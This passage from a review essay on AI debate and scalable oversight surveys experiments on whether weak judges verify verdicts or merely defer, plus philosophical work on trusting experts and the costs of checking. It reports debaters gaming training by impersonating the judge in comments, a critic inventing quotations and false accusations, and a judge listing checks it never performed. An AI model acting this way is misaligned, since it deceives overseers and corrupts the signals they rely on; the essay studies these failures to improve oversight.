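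They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. This keeps a judge from scoring well by accepting every answer. If 74% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 43%.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. One of the three gains fell from 14 points to about 7 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. For all three pairs that improved, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers under debate.

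Elasky and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, review transcripts to find out how the judges reached their verdicts. Opus recorded whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table shows these results beside the judges' error rates.

| Judge and task | Wrong verdicts: consultancy, debate | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
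|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 19.5%, 12.1% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 19.2%, 8.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 30.3%, 19.3% | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 18.1%, 16.9% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 23.6%, 22.4% | 67%, 53% |

The fourth row shows why correct verdicts are a poor measure of checking. When gpt-oss-20B read debates instead of consultancies, its error rate hardly changed, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on its own work fell by 51 percentage points. It had begun to summarise what the debaters said.

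Nobody compared Claude Opus's labels in this review with a human reader's, and for the code tasks it read only about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and true answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore trust the large differences between judges more than the exact percentages.

A judge can also do its own checking without testing anything that matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that had to construct a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points and branch sizes adding up to a given total *s*. The program rejected *s* only if it was below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a new test with *n* and *s* both equal to 3, worked out that the total could not be below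 5, and rejected the program. That verdict was verified, because a correct program would have passed the test.

In another debate, a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0, and the critic named that input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, produced a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have. It accepted the program and reported 99% confidence. A list of checks in a transcript is therefore not proof that the judge carried them out.

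In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 also came within three points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic would get the same score as the critic, so the scores alone cannot show that these judges checked the criticism. The case that they did depends on the review.

### What judges believed beforehand

An accurate judge may have known the answer before the debate began. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, addressed this by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false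 one, with three short turns each. About half the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. People who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not statistically significant.

These figures are weaker evidence for debate than they first appear. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If some members were guessing, guessing again would have moved the group back towards 50% even if the debate had taught them nothing. The percentages imply that the group had only about 92 people, so its final score of 57.6% could easily be due to chance. Chance could also explain the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores.

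A separate group of judges read debates and then discussed them with other people. These judges started at 52.0% and had reached 63.0% after reading, before the discussion. The rise was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, but this result is harder to dismiss because the rise was away from 50% and so cannot be a return to it. Both results are consistent with a modest benefit from debate.

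Asking people the question before the debate separates those who learned something from those who already knew the answer, but it does not show what changed their minds. The debaters were copies of one model, so people could not simply side with the more expert one. They might still have chosen the more confident or better written case without checking any of its claims.

Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked whether a later accident involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Understanding the first debate should help, because the reader would have learned that commercial supersonic aircraft existed, but remembering which debater won would not. People answered 58.4% of the new questions correctly, which was not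 reliably better than chance.

AI judges could often choose the true statement before reading any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 85.3% of the time before the debate and 78.9% afterwards, although this fall could be due to chance. Without the earlier score, 78.9% would look like a respectable result. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%.

To imitate mistaken people, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After debate, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among Sonnet judges with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those with a true one. Debate seemed to push each group further towards its assigned belief, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is unclear how much these runs reveal about open-mindedness, because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

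### When deference is a good strategy

Recchia and colleagues designed two studies around the ordinary case, in which the model is usually right and its users know it. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. Participants were told that the model was right most of the time but not always. Someone who always deferred to the model would score 75%, so an oversight method has to beat 75% to show that people added anything.

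Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Recchia and colleagues found that reading these arguments made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no advantage overall. An overall score alone would have hidden this improvement, which occurred in the cases where a judge is needed.

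In the second study, people read long answers from the model and then researched them online. Some also received the model's advice on how to do the research. After the research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Looking for evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that people have checked an answer, since they can find material that agrees with a false answer and miss what contradicts it.

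Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. The original researchers thought cross-examining the model had helped. But on factual questions, people who continued past the first exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the success could have come from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

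Someone can score higher than a model without assessing any arguments by relying on her own knowledge where she is certain and accepting the model's answers elsewhere. Suppose she knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right on 75% of the others. She scores 82.5%, which is higher than the model's score unless the model also correctly answers every question she is certain about.

### Trusting an agreement

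*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a protocol in which the two models try to agree. The experiment used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, each model looked for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, and could then adopt the other's answer. A weak model read the exchange and judged.

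| How the judge or answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Weak judge after two separate consultancies | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models, with no judge | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have reached 50% by guessing at random. On average, the debate judges did no better than that, though some did on the easier questions. Debate seems to help greatly when its judges are instead compared with a judge working alone.

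Disagreement resolution did better because the models usually settled on an answer themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted 605 of the 607 answers they had agreed on. The judge's accuracy implies that more than 200 of those answers were wrong. The questions were hard, so even a judge that checked the answers might have missed most of these errors. But because this judge accepted almost every answer, its score measures how often the models agreed on the correct one.

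The new protocol's advantage depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lost by about 3 points for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think weak judges find it easier to verify an agreement than to choose between sophisticated arguments. But their count of accepted answers suggests that the weak judge was deferring to the agreement rather than verifying it. Deferring can still be useful if the experts are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but it doesn't protect the judge from experts who agree on a falsehood.

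Judges can also defer to each other. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Sonnet on a panel to discuss a debate they had all read. Judges in the minority changed their answers about 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Across these panels, a minority judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than one with the wrong answer was to correct it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, most clearly with seven members. People gained nothing measurable from discussion after they had read the debate.

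### A judge with a few fact checks

A small experiment described in a 2026 blog post found, surprisingly, that a judge did worse when it could check some facts than when it could check none. The experimenter invented three fictional worlds and wrote a page about each. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B then debated 106 questions about these worlds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong answer. The judge never saw the page, but could ask a third copy, a fixed number of times, whether the text supported a particular claim from the debate.

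| Fact checks allowed | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without fact checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge had picked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater to check, and the fact-checker marked it false. In one debate, the judge checked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid without dispute. The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered that the text did not address the question. It answered "no", and the judge stopped trusting the honest debater.

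About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and when the fact-checker confirmed it, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case.

The second kind of mistake would matter outside this experiment. A true but irrelevant claim passes the check whichever answer is right, so the result should not affect the verdict. The judge's check therefore left its verdict no more verified than before. Verifying a verdict includes choosing what to check, and in the number-adding example the honest debater made that choice for the judge.

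With no fact checks, the larger judge was right about 98% of the time about worlds that nobody had ever described to it, so it could not have known the answers or looked them up. It may have noticed that one case was more coherent, or the debating model may have argued less well for falsehoods. Either would make the judge's verdicts accurate against these debaters, but a debater trained to lie fluently might remove both clues.

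This was a small test with one family of models, and much of the result depends on a careless fact-checker. Each of the first four rows covers 318 debates, three per question, so those debates were not independent. The last row covers only 39 debates, and a judge with a true error rate of 7% could plausibly get all of them right. The experimenter considered the fact-checker's mistakes a problem with the design more than a deep weakness of debate. The results show that a little checking can make a judge less accurate, and perhaps that enough checking makes up for the loss.

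### Judges under pressure from training

The experiments described so far used debaters that had not been trained against the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained theirs, and measured how accurate the judge's verdicts remained using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that does no better than chance scores 0.

When Alice trained without a critic, this correlation fell steadily while her reward rose. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating Alice's steps. When Bob criticised her solutions, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the judge continued to work through the mathematics.

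In this case, accuracy and signs of checking declined together. The signs are only suggestive, because the length of an assessment doesn't reliably show how careful it was. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate protected the judge.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so it probably could not solve the problems alone. Bob invented quotations from Alice and falsely accused her of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more accurate, but it also made her more aggressive. She wrote in capital letters and made accusations against Bob.

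A further experiment tested whether a critic that could recognise correct solutions could also persuade the judge. The researchers trained the critic, Bob, with access to the true answers. When they rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, he learned to do it. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to give the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, so being right gave him only a limited advantage with this judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

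### Which explanations the experiments rule out

The table compares what these experiments scored with what their results can distinguish.

| Experiment | Main score | Did the judge already know? | Did the judge defer or guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues, code and puzzles | Macro-F1 | Partly separated, by comparison with verdicts on the bare answer | Partly separated, by a model's review of transcripts |
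| Carro and colleagues, little-known science | Accuracy before and after | Separated | Not separated |
| Jiang and colleagues, expert questions | Accuracy | Mostly separated, since judges alone did badly | Not by accuracy, but the count of accepted agreements points to deference |
| Recchia and colleagues, questions with GPT-4's help | Accuracy and probabilities before and after | Separated | Partly separated, by comparing cases where the model was right and wrong |
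| Fictional worlds, with fact checks | Dishonest debater's win rate | Separated, since the worlds were invented | Not separated without reading the transcripts |
| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics | Correlation with the truth, and Alice's accuracy | Not separated, since the judge could solve many problems | Partly separated, by a review of the judge's reasoning |

None of these scores corresponds exactly to a verified verdict. Researchers have tried several measurements that come closer, and could try others.

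Asking judges for their answer before and after the debate is the easiest measure to add. It shows which judges already knew the answer, and whether the debate corrected mistaken judges or misled those who were right. Carro and colleagues did this, as did Recchia and colleagues. It cannot distinguish a judge who learned from an argument from one who gave in to it.

Calibration measures whether a judge's confidence matches how often she is right. Michael and colleagues scored their judges' probabilities, and Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Judges with a rating of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so high confidence was a useful but not a strong sign of a correct verdict. Calibration has other uses in training, but it cannot identify deference. A judge who always trusts the first speaker, says she is 90% sure,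 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated without checking anything.

A stronger test is to make the dishonest debater more persuasive and see whether the verdicts stay the same. A judge who adds 5 and 8 should get 13 however eloquently someone argues for 14. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that persuasion helped the honest side more in their setting. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against the judge. When they also prompted Bob to mislead the weakened judge, its verdicts became less accurate. An experiment that gradually made only the dishonest debater more persuasive would show how much persuasion it takes to mislead each judge.

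Researchers can also remove the decisive argument. Elasky and colleagues came close by removing whole speeches. In the three successful pairs, leaving out everything after the opening speeches changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts. Leaving out the critic's opening as well had a large effect, raising Opus 4.5's error rate from 20% to 37%. But the critic's opening contained both a verdict on the answer and the reasons for it, so a judge who merely copied the verdict would also have done worse without that speech.

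An experimenter could test whether a judge relies on the critic's reason or simply defers to the critic by keeping the "I disagree" and replacing the reason with an irrelevant one of the same length. A judge who had relied on the reason should then be much less willing to reject the answer, while a judge who had deferred would reject it as before. None of the experiments above did this.

None of these experiments changed the facts while keeping the debaters' arguments the same, which would be the most direct test for a verified verdict. In the number-adding example, an experimenter could change the 5 in the list to a 6, so that the total is 55, and update that number wherever the debaters mention it. The honest debater would still object that the last pair does not make 14. Only a judge who checked that sum would change her verdict to 55. For the faulty program, the experimenter could add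 the missing rule for an input of 0 and leave the critic's objection in place. Such tests need tasks where the experimenter can change the correct answer cleanly and know that it has changed, which is easy with sums and short programs but much harder with a research plan.

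## When should a judge be required to verify the verdict?

A judge who checks the sums herself takes longer than one who defers to the first speaker. Researchers who work on debate and philosophers who study trust in experts disagree about when the extra time is worthwhile. Some want a person to understand every answer she relies on. Others would let her act on an answer she cannot verify, as long as she knows how confident to be in it or it comes from a reliable source.

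### Understanding the answer

Bowman (2023) takes the strictest view in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the research programme that included the debates run by Michael and colleagues. He hoped that whenever people rely on an answer, someone has "fully understood why that answer is correct". On this view, the person uses the models to reach that understanding, and so hardly defers to them.

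In Bowman's version of debate, the judge should report high confidence only if a debater has given her fully satisfactory reasons. If one debater argues clearly and answers every point its opponent makes, but leaves some of the judge's own questions open, she should stay at 50-50, even though that debater argued much better. Bowman accepts that many debates will then end without an answer, as long as judges are right when they do decide.

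His best argument is that people cannot assume a model is trying to tell them the truth. He compares debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. He also thinks an unreliable answer is of little use when nobody knows the reasons for it, and gives the example of asking a model which molecules might treat a new disease. This example is less convincing, because a laboratory that could test molecules cheaply could use a list on which one in ten worked, even without an explanation.

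Judges who were asked for full understanding still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions after months of practice. Bowman therefore also wants an opponent who points out flaws. He admits that his approach fails if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any person, and that people may have blind spots that training cannot remove.

A judge can verify an answer without this much understanding, as the example of the colour-blind verifier showed. Bowman himself would let debaters present code for the judge to run, and she can see that a program gives the right output without knowing how it works. If she insisted on understanding the program, she would reject answers she could have verified.

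### Knowing how unsure to be

Michael and colleagues think debate can still be useful when a judge cannot verify some answers, provided that she is well calibrated. If she reports 60% confidence after a debate she could not resolve, people who rely on her know not to stake much on the answer. As a fallback, they suggest that judges decide only for a side that has given positive proof, which would stop judges from treating an opponent's silence as evidence.

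The scoring rule gave judges a reason to be calibrated. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that penalty, she scored −1 if she said 50% and 0 if she was certain and right. A calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect to score about −0.47 if she stops, so another round may be worth the penalty. At 99.5%, she can expect about −0.045, so she should stop even if one more round would settle the question.

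This rule penalizes an error equally whether the question is trivial or dangerous. Someone planning to base an important decision on the verdict would want the judge to continue longer.

The judges were also overconfident when they were most sure. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right only 88% of the time. Ambiguous questions probably explain some of this, since Michael and colleagues estimated that even an excellent judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. But anyone who relied on these verdicts and expected at most one error in 20 would have got more than twice as many errors.

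Training the judge better may help. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk on this research, the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments believed consultants about 90% of the time. In follow-up work led by Samuel Arnesen, researchers trained a calibrated judge and found that its accuracy still rose as the debaters became stronger.

A judge's calibration is harder to confirm than her accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (2026) considers a model that gets about 16% of the questions wrong on a test of about 14,000. It estimates that the test can measure the model's accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points at best, and its calibration to within 2.8.

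### Choosing which expert to believe

On the most permissive view, a judge may simply defer to a reliable source, as people do with doctors and mechanics. Deferring is harder when two apparent experts disagree, which Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions about the subject that she trusts enough to settle the dispute, so she has to assess the experts instead.

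Goldman was replying to John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. In another example, someone with her eyes closed hears a man describing the passing cars. If she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold, she should stop believing him, even though she knows nothing about the cars.

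Goldman suggested five things a novice could consider. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use them and that they often help. But he argues that in a lasting dispute, a novice would need the expertise she lacks to apply them deeply enough. The last column of the table shows how the five apply to a debate between two copies of one model.

| What the novice considers | Levy's objection | In AI debate |
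|---|---|---|
| Which expert argues better | A skilled debater will outshine a genuine expert who argues badly. | The copies are equally skilled, but one answer may be easier to argue for. |
| Whether other experts agree | Outsiders cannot tell whether those experts are independent enough. | More copies of the model would probably share its mistakes. |
| What people who assess experts think | The novice has to decide which of these people to trust. | The judge has to trust whoever evaluated the model. |
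| Interests and biases | Each side accuses the other of having them. | Both debaters want to win, so this does not separate them. |
| Track record | The sides dispute what counts as a success. | Developers can test a model on thousands of questions, but only ones with known answers. |

On the second row, Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea for a novice. But he denies that Goldman's supporting principle about non-independent opinions is true in general.

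Even a good track record can be hard to interpret. Levy points out that if your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can fit them, but not whether you needed them. He concludes that people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can check credentials conscientiously and still choose the wrong expert. He would change novices' surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to recognise, rather than teach novices to choose better.

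His objection to judging experts by their arguments also applies to debate, where the judge rewards the side that argues better. A partial answer is that the judge does not have to assess the whole argument. In the number-adding example, she might be a novice at long sums but can still check 5 + 8. If a debate never reaches a step she can assess for herself, the objection applies in full.

### Weighing a model's answer with other evidence

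Someone who has found a reliable source must still decide what to do with her own evidence. According to a view called preemptionism, she should set it aside. If a model is right 95% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, overruling it whenever she disagrees will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

Lange (2025) rejects this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. A source that is usually right may still have missed something the user knows. People who have learned to trust a bad authority may have no way to notice their mistake. And a user who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained output is left with no reasons. Lange thinks all these problems are worse with AI, partly because a model may show none of the hesitation that warns people about a human expert.

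He proposes that the user treat the model's answer as one strong reason among others. She should withhold or reconsider her trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the model.
- There is evidence that the model is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A person or model of similar reliability disagrees.
- She has evidence of her own that the model has plausibly not considered.

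A user who finds none of these problems should defer to the model, whatever its answer. This makes the proposal closer to preemptionism than it first appears.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, so the odds in favour of its answer are 19 to 1. The user has separate evidence that favours the other answer by 3 to 1. Combined, the odds are 19 to 3 in favour of the model's answer, or about 86%. She should still accept it, but her estimated risk of error has risen from 5% to nearly 14%, which may be enough to make a check worthwhile. If the model had already considered her evidence, this calculation would count it twice.

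A debate judge faces the third situation whenever two equally reliable models defend different answers. Under Lange's rule, she should then not simply defer to either. He also thinks few current systems have proved reliable enough to justify deference, although some medical imaging systems come close.

### When checking is worth its cost

Someone who mainly wants a good outcome can use a simple rule. She should check an answer when

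(error rate without checking − error rate with checking) × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, checking reduces this to 1%, and each check costs $100. Checking is worth doing if an error would cost $10,000, because it prevents an average loss of $400, but not if an error would cost $1,000, because it then prevents an average loss of only $40. It breaks even when an error would cost $2,500.

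She can also abstain and lose the value the answer would have had to her. The table shows the average loss from each option if that value is 1,000.

| Loss from an error | Accept unchecked | Check | Abstain | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 110 | 1,000 | Accept |
| 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 | Check |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | Abstain |

The user with the conflicting evidence has a 14% risk of error instead of 5%. If an error costs 1,000, a check that catches four errors in five would save her about 109 on average, so it would just be worth the price.

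*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also includes the cost of redoing the task when a check finds an error. If redoing it costs 500, the check in the example is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than 3,000.

A check is also worthless if its result could not change what the person does next. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), language models could pay to test a collaborator before starting a task. Testing was the best choice in 42 of 74 scenarios. The models ran 108 unnecessary tests, and 107 of them were on the collaborator that was certain to stay the same. Results for that collaborator would have remained valid for longer, but they were not worth the fee.

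*Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines how long a reviewer should keep checking. In its main model, each extra minute catches the same share of the remaining errors, so a sensible reviewer stops when the errors she would catch in the next minute are no longer worth the time. She then leaves the same number of errors however many there were at the start, unless there were too few to justify any checking. A more accurate AI model therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce the number of errors in the finished work.

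In the same model, the reviewer loses more by trusting too much than by trusting too little. If one unit is the effort of checking enough to catch about 63% of errors, she can lose 6.7 units by thinking errors are ten times rarer than they are, but 1.4 by thinking they are ten times more common. These figures depend on how quickly checking finds errors, but under other assumptions, trusting too much still led to faster and worse work in 11 of 12 comparisons. Someone who does not know an AI model's error rate should therefore lean towards checking.

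### Why the rule misleads in training

The rule assumes that the debaters' 5% error rate does not depend on what the judge does. This may be roughly right for someone using a finished model, but during training the debaters adapt to whatever the judge leaves unchecked.

Suppose a judge accepts any claim that comes with a citation. At first, only 5% of these claims are false and an error costs 1,000, so under the rule she doesn't look up the sources. But debaters can then win as easily with invented citations as with real ones, so they have no reason in training to find real ones. If the share of false claims rises to 30%, a check that reduces it to 1% would save 290, nearly three times its cost. The judge won't know that the share has risen, because she would have to look up the sources to find out.

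The rule also understates the loss from a wrong verdict. A wrong verdict in training can teach a debater a habit that it repeats in later answers. If unchecked verdicts raise the finished model's error rate by one percentage point, it will give 10,000 more wrong answers for every million questions. A developer who counts only the damage from errors during training will therefore check too few verdicts.

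### Auditing a sample

A developer can discourage shortcuts without checking every debate. Suppose honest arguments win 70% of the time, while a dishonest shortcut always wins unless the judge audits the debate and exposes it. If a win earns 1 point and a loss earns 0, the judge has to audit more than 30% of debates to make honesty the better choice. If a debater instead loses 9 points when the judge exposes a shortcut, the judge has to audit only a little more than 3%.

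Auditing only some debates works only if the debaters cannot predict which ones the judge will audit. If the penalties are heavy, a mistaken audit badly hurts an honest debater. Rare, large penalties also make it harder for a model to learn what it did wrong.

Audits also show how the error rate is changing. If a judge audits 300 randomly chosen debates and finds no wrong verdicts, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 debates without an error. She also has to keep sampling, because last month's results may not apply to the current debaters. The required sample grows faster when she tests calibration. *The Verification Tax* finds that when the precision a tester needs is proportional to the error rate, halving that rate at least roughly quadruples the sample required.

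*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a more targeted method, in which a program uses a confidence score to decide whether to accept each AI output or send it to an expert, who can correct it. The method's limits on errors hold even if an adversary chooses the cases, so it does not depend on a fixed error rate like the 5% in the simple rule. But the expert must be able to recognise a correct answer.

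Human time is scarce, so developers may want to use other AI systems as auditors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the auditor and the model it audits fail in the same ways, the share of work that seems verified can hold steady while reliability falls. People would therefore have to check some of the AI audits themselves.

### Code with reliable tests

Code is the easiest case for requiring verification. If a set of tests costs 1 to run instead of 100, and still reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%, it is worth running whenever an error would cost more than 25. A judge should run the tests every time, in training and in use.

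A judge should not confuse tests with other signs of quality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where software automatically checks that each change an AI agent submits follows a fixed format, but passing this check does not show that the change is correct. The book also discusses experiments in which people examined AI outputs more closely when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. So a developer who wants reviewers to verify code can do more by giving them good tests than by telling them to be careful.

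Debate is still useful when tests exist, because a critic can look for an input that the tests missed and the judge can run the program on it. During training, the developer should hide some tests from the debaters, which might otherwise learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

### A research plan with a distant result

Suppose two models disagree about which of two five-year research plans a laboratory should fund. The plan's results will come too late to help the judge, and nobody knows how often the models are right about plans like these. Lange's first condition probably also applies, because a good record on short experiments doesn't show that a model can plan five years of work.

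The judge can still check parts of each plan, such as whether earlier studies found what the debaters claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that when the science is unsettled, debaters might propose experiments for the judge to run. Suppose a plan costs 2 million and has a 40% chance of failing. A pilot study costs 50,000 and would expose a quarter of the failing plans without rejecting any good ones. The pilot would save 200,000 on average, which is more than it costs, so the laboratory should run it.

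If AI systems come to understand some subjects better than people do, evaluators will have to look more at how a system reached its answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether the system's reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. For a judge who cannot wait for the result, testability matters most, since a bad plan can easily be plausible and consistent. The paper also calls for AI systems to say what would make their conclusions fail. If a debater has to say which first-year results would count against its plan, the laboratory can fund one year and use the results to decide whether to continue.

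The judge should therefore verify whatever she can easily check, and may use a model's track record to help her choose between plans that pass those checks. In training, rewarding a model for the results of pilot studies would be safer than rewarding it for the judge's overall opinion of a plan.

### A moral question with no agreed answer

A judge might also have to decide whether average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize people's average welfare, is correct. She can check whether an argument is valid, whether its factual premises are true, and whether a debater has described the opposing view fairly. But arguments for incompatible answers could pass all these checks, so passing them does not verify a verdict. She also cannot apply the cost rule, because without an agreed answer nobody can measure how often she is wrong.

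In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers how people might still get good answers. One plan assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems' reasoning on its quality, not on whether they agreed with its conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

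Another plan, from Carl Shulman, is to train AI systems to reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test the systems on questions with answers that people can check, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the best performers on philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, but acknowledges that plans to do so might fail. A system could reason perfectly from the wrong starting intuitions. The best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might also be equally good philosophers, in which case grading their reasoning would never settle which of them was right.

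Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting answers that different systems converge on. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it independently. But Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, so they might agree because they learned the same mistake from us.

The answers to some questions about values depend on who is asking. *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that what people say they want can differ from what they want, and that both can differ from what they would want after careful thought. A judge who sees only the instruction cannot assess those differences. The talk proposes having an AI system help people reflect, then asking whether they think their new instruction is better than the old one, although a manipulated person might also say yes, as the talk acknowledges.

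For contested moral questions, then, requiring the judge to verify her verdict amounts to forbidding her from giving one. She can still report which arguments failed and which premises each answer depends on. Marchal and colleagues similarly want AI systems to explain why a dispute exists. In training, a developer can reward debaters for exposing invalid arguments and false factual claims without rewarding either side's moral conclusion.

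### Decisions that affect someone else

The cost rule works best when the person who decides also bears the loss. Suppose an office uses an AI debate to decide who receives a grant. The office loses little by refusing a deserving applicant, so if it counts only its own losses, it will seldom check the verdict. Counting the applicant's loss as well would help, but she may also reasonably want to know why the office refused her.

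If the office says only that its system is right 95% of the time, she has no specific claim to dispute, but if it says that her income is too high, she can show that it used the wrong figure. She may well have evidence that the debaters lacked, so giving her reasons can also make the decision more accurate.

Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to provide an audit trail showing the evidence for a conclusion, the tools the system used and how it vetted its sources. They warn that current models can produce a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. This matters less if the office agrees to make its decision depend on the reasons it gives. The office can then check those reasons, whether or not they led the model to its answer, and withdraw the decision if they are false.

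In such cases, the judge should verify the stated reasons even when the cost rule would let her skip the check, and she should keep a record so that someone else can repeat it. If she cannot, she should not decide against the applicant based on the debate. Requiring this would be excessive when a patient wants advice about a scan. Knowing how often a well-tested system is right may be enough for patients, because they still choose what to do about its answer.
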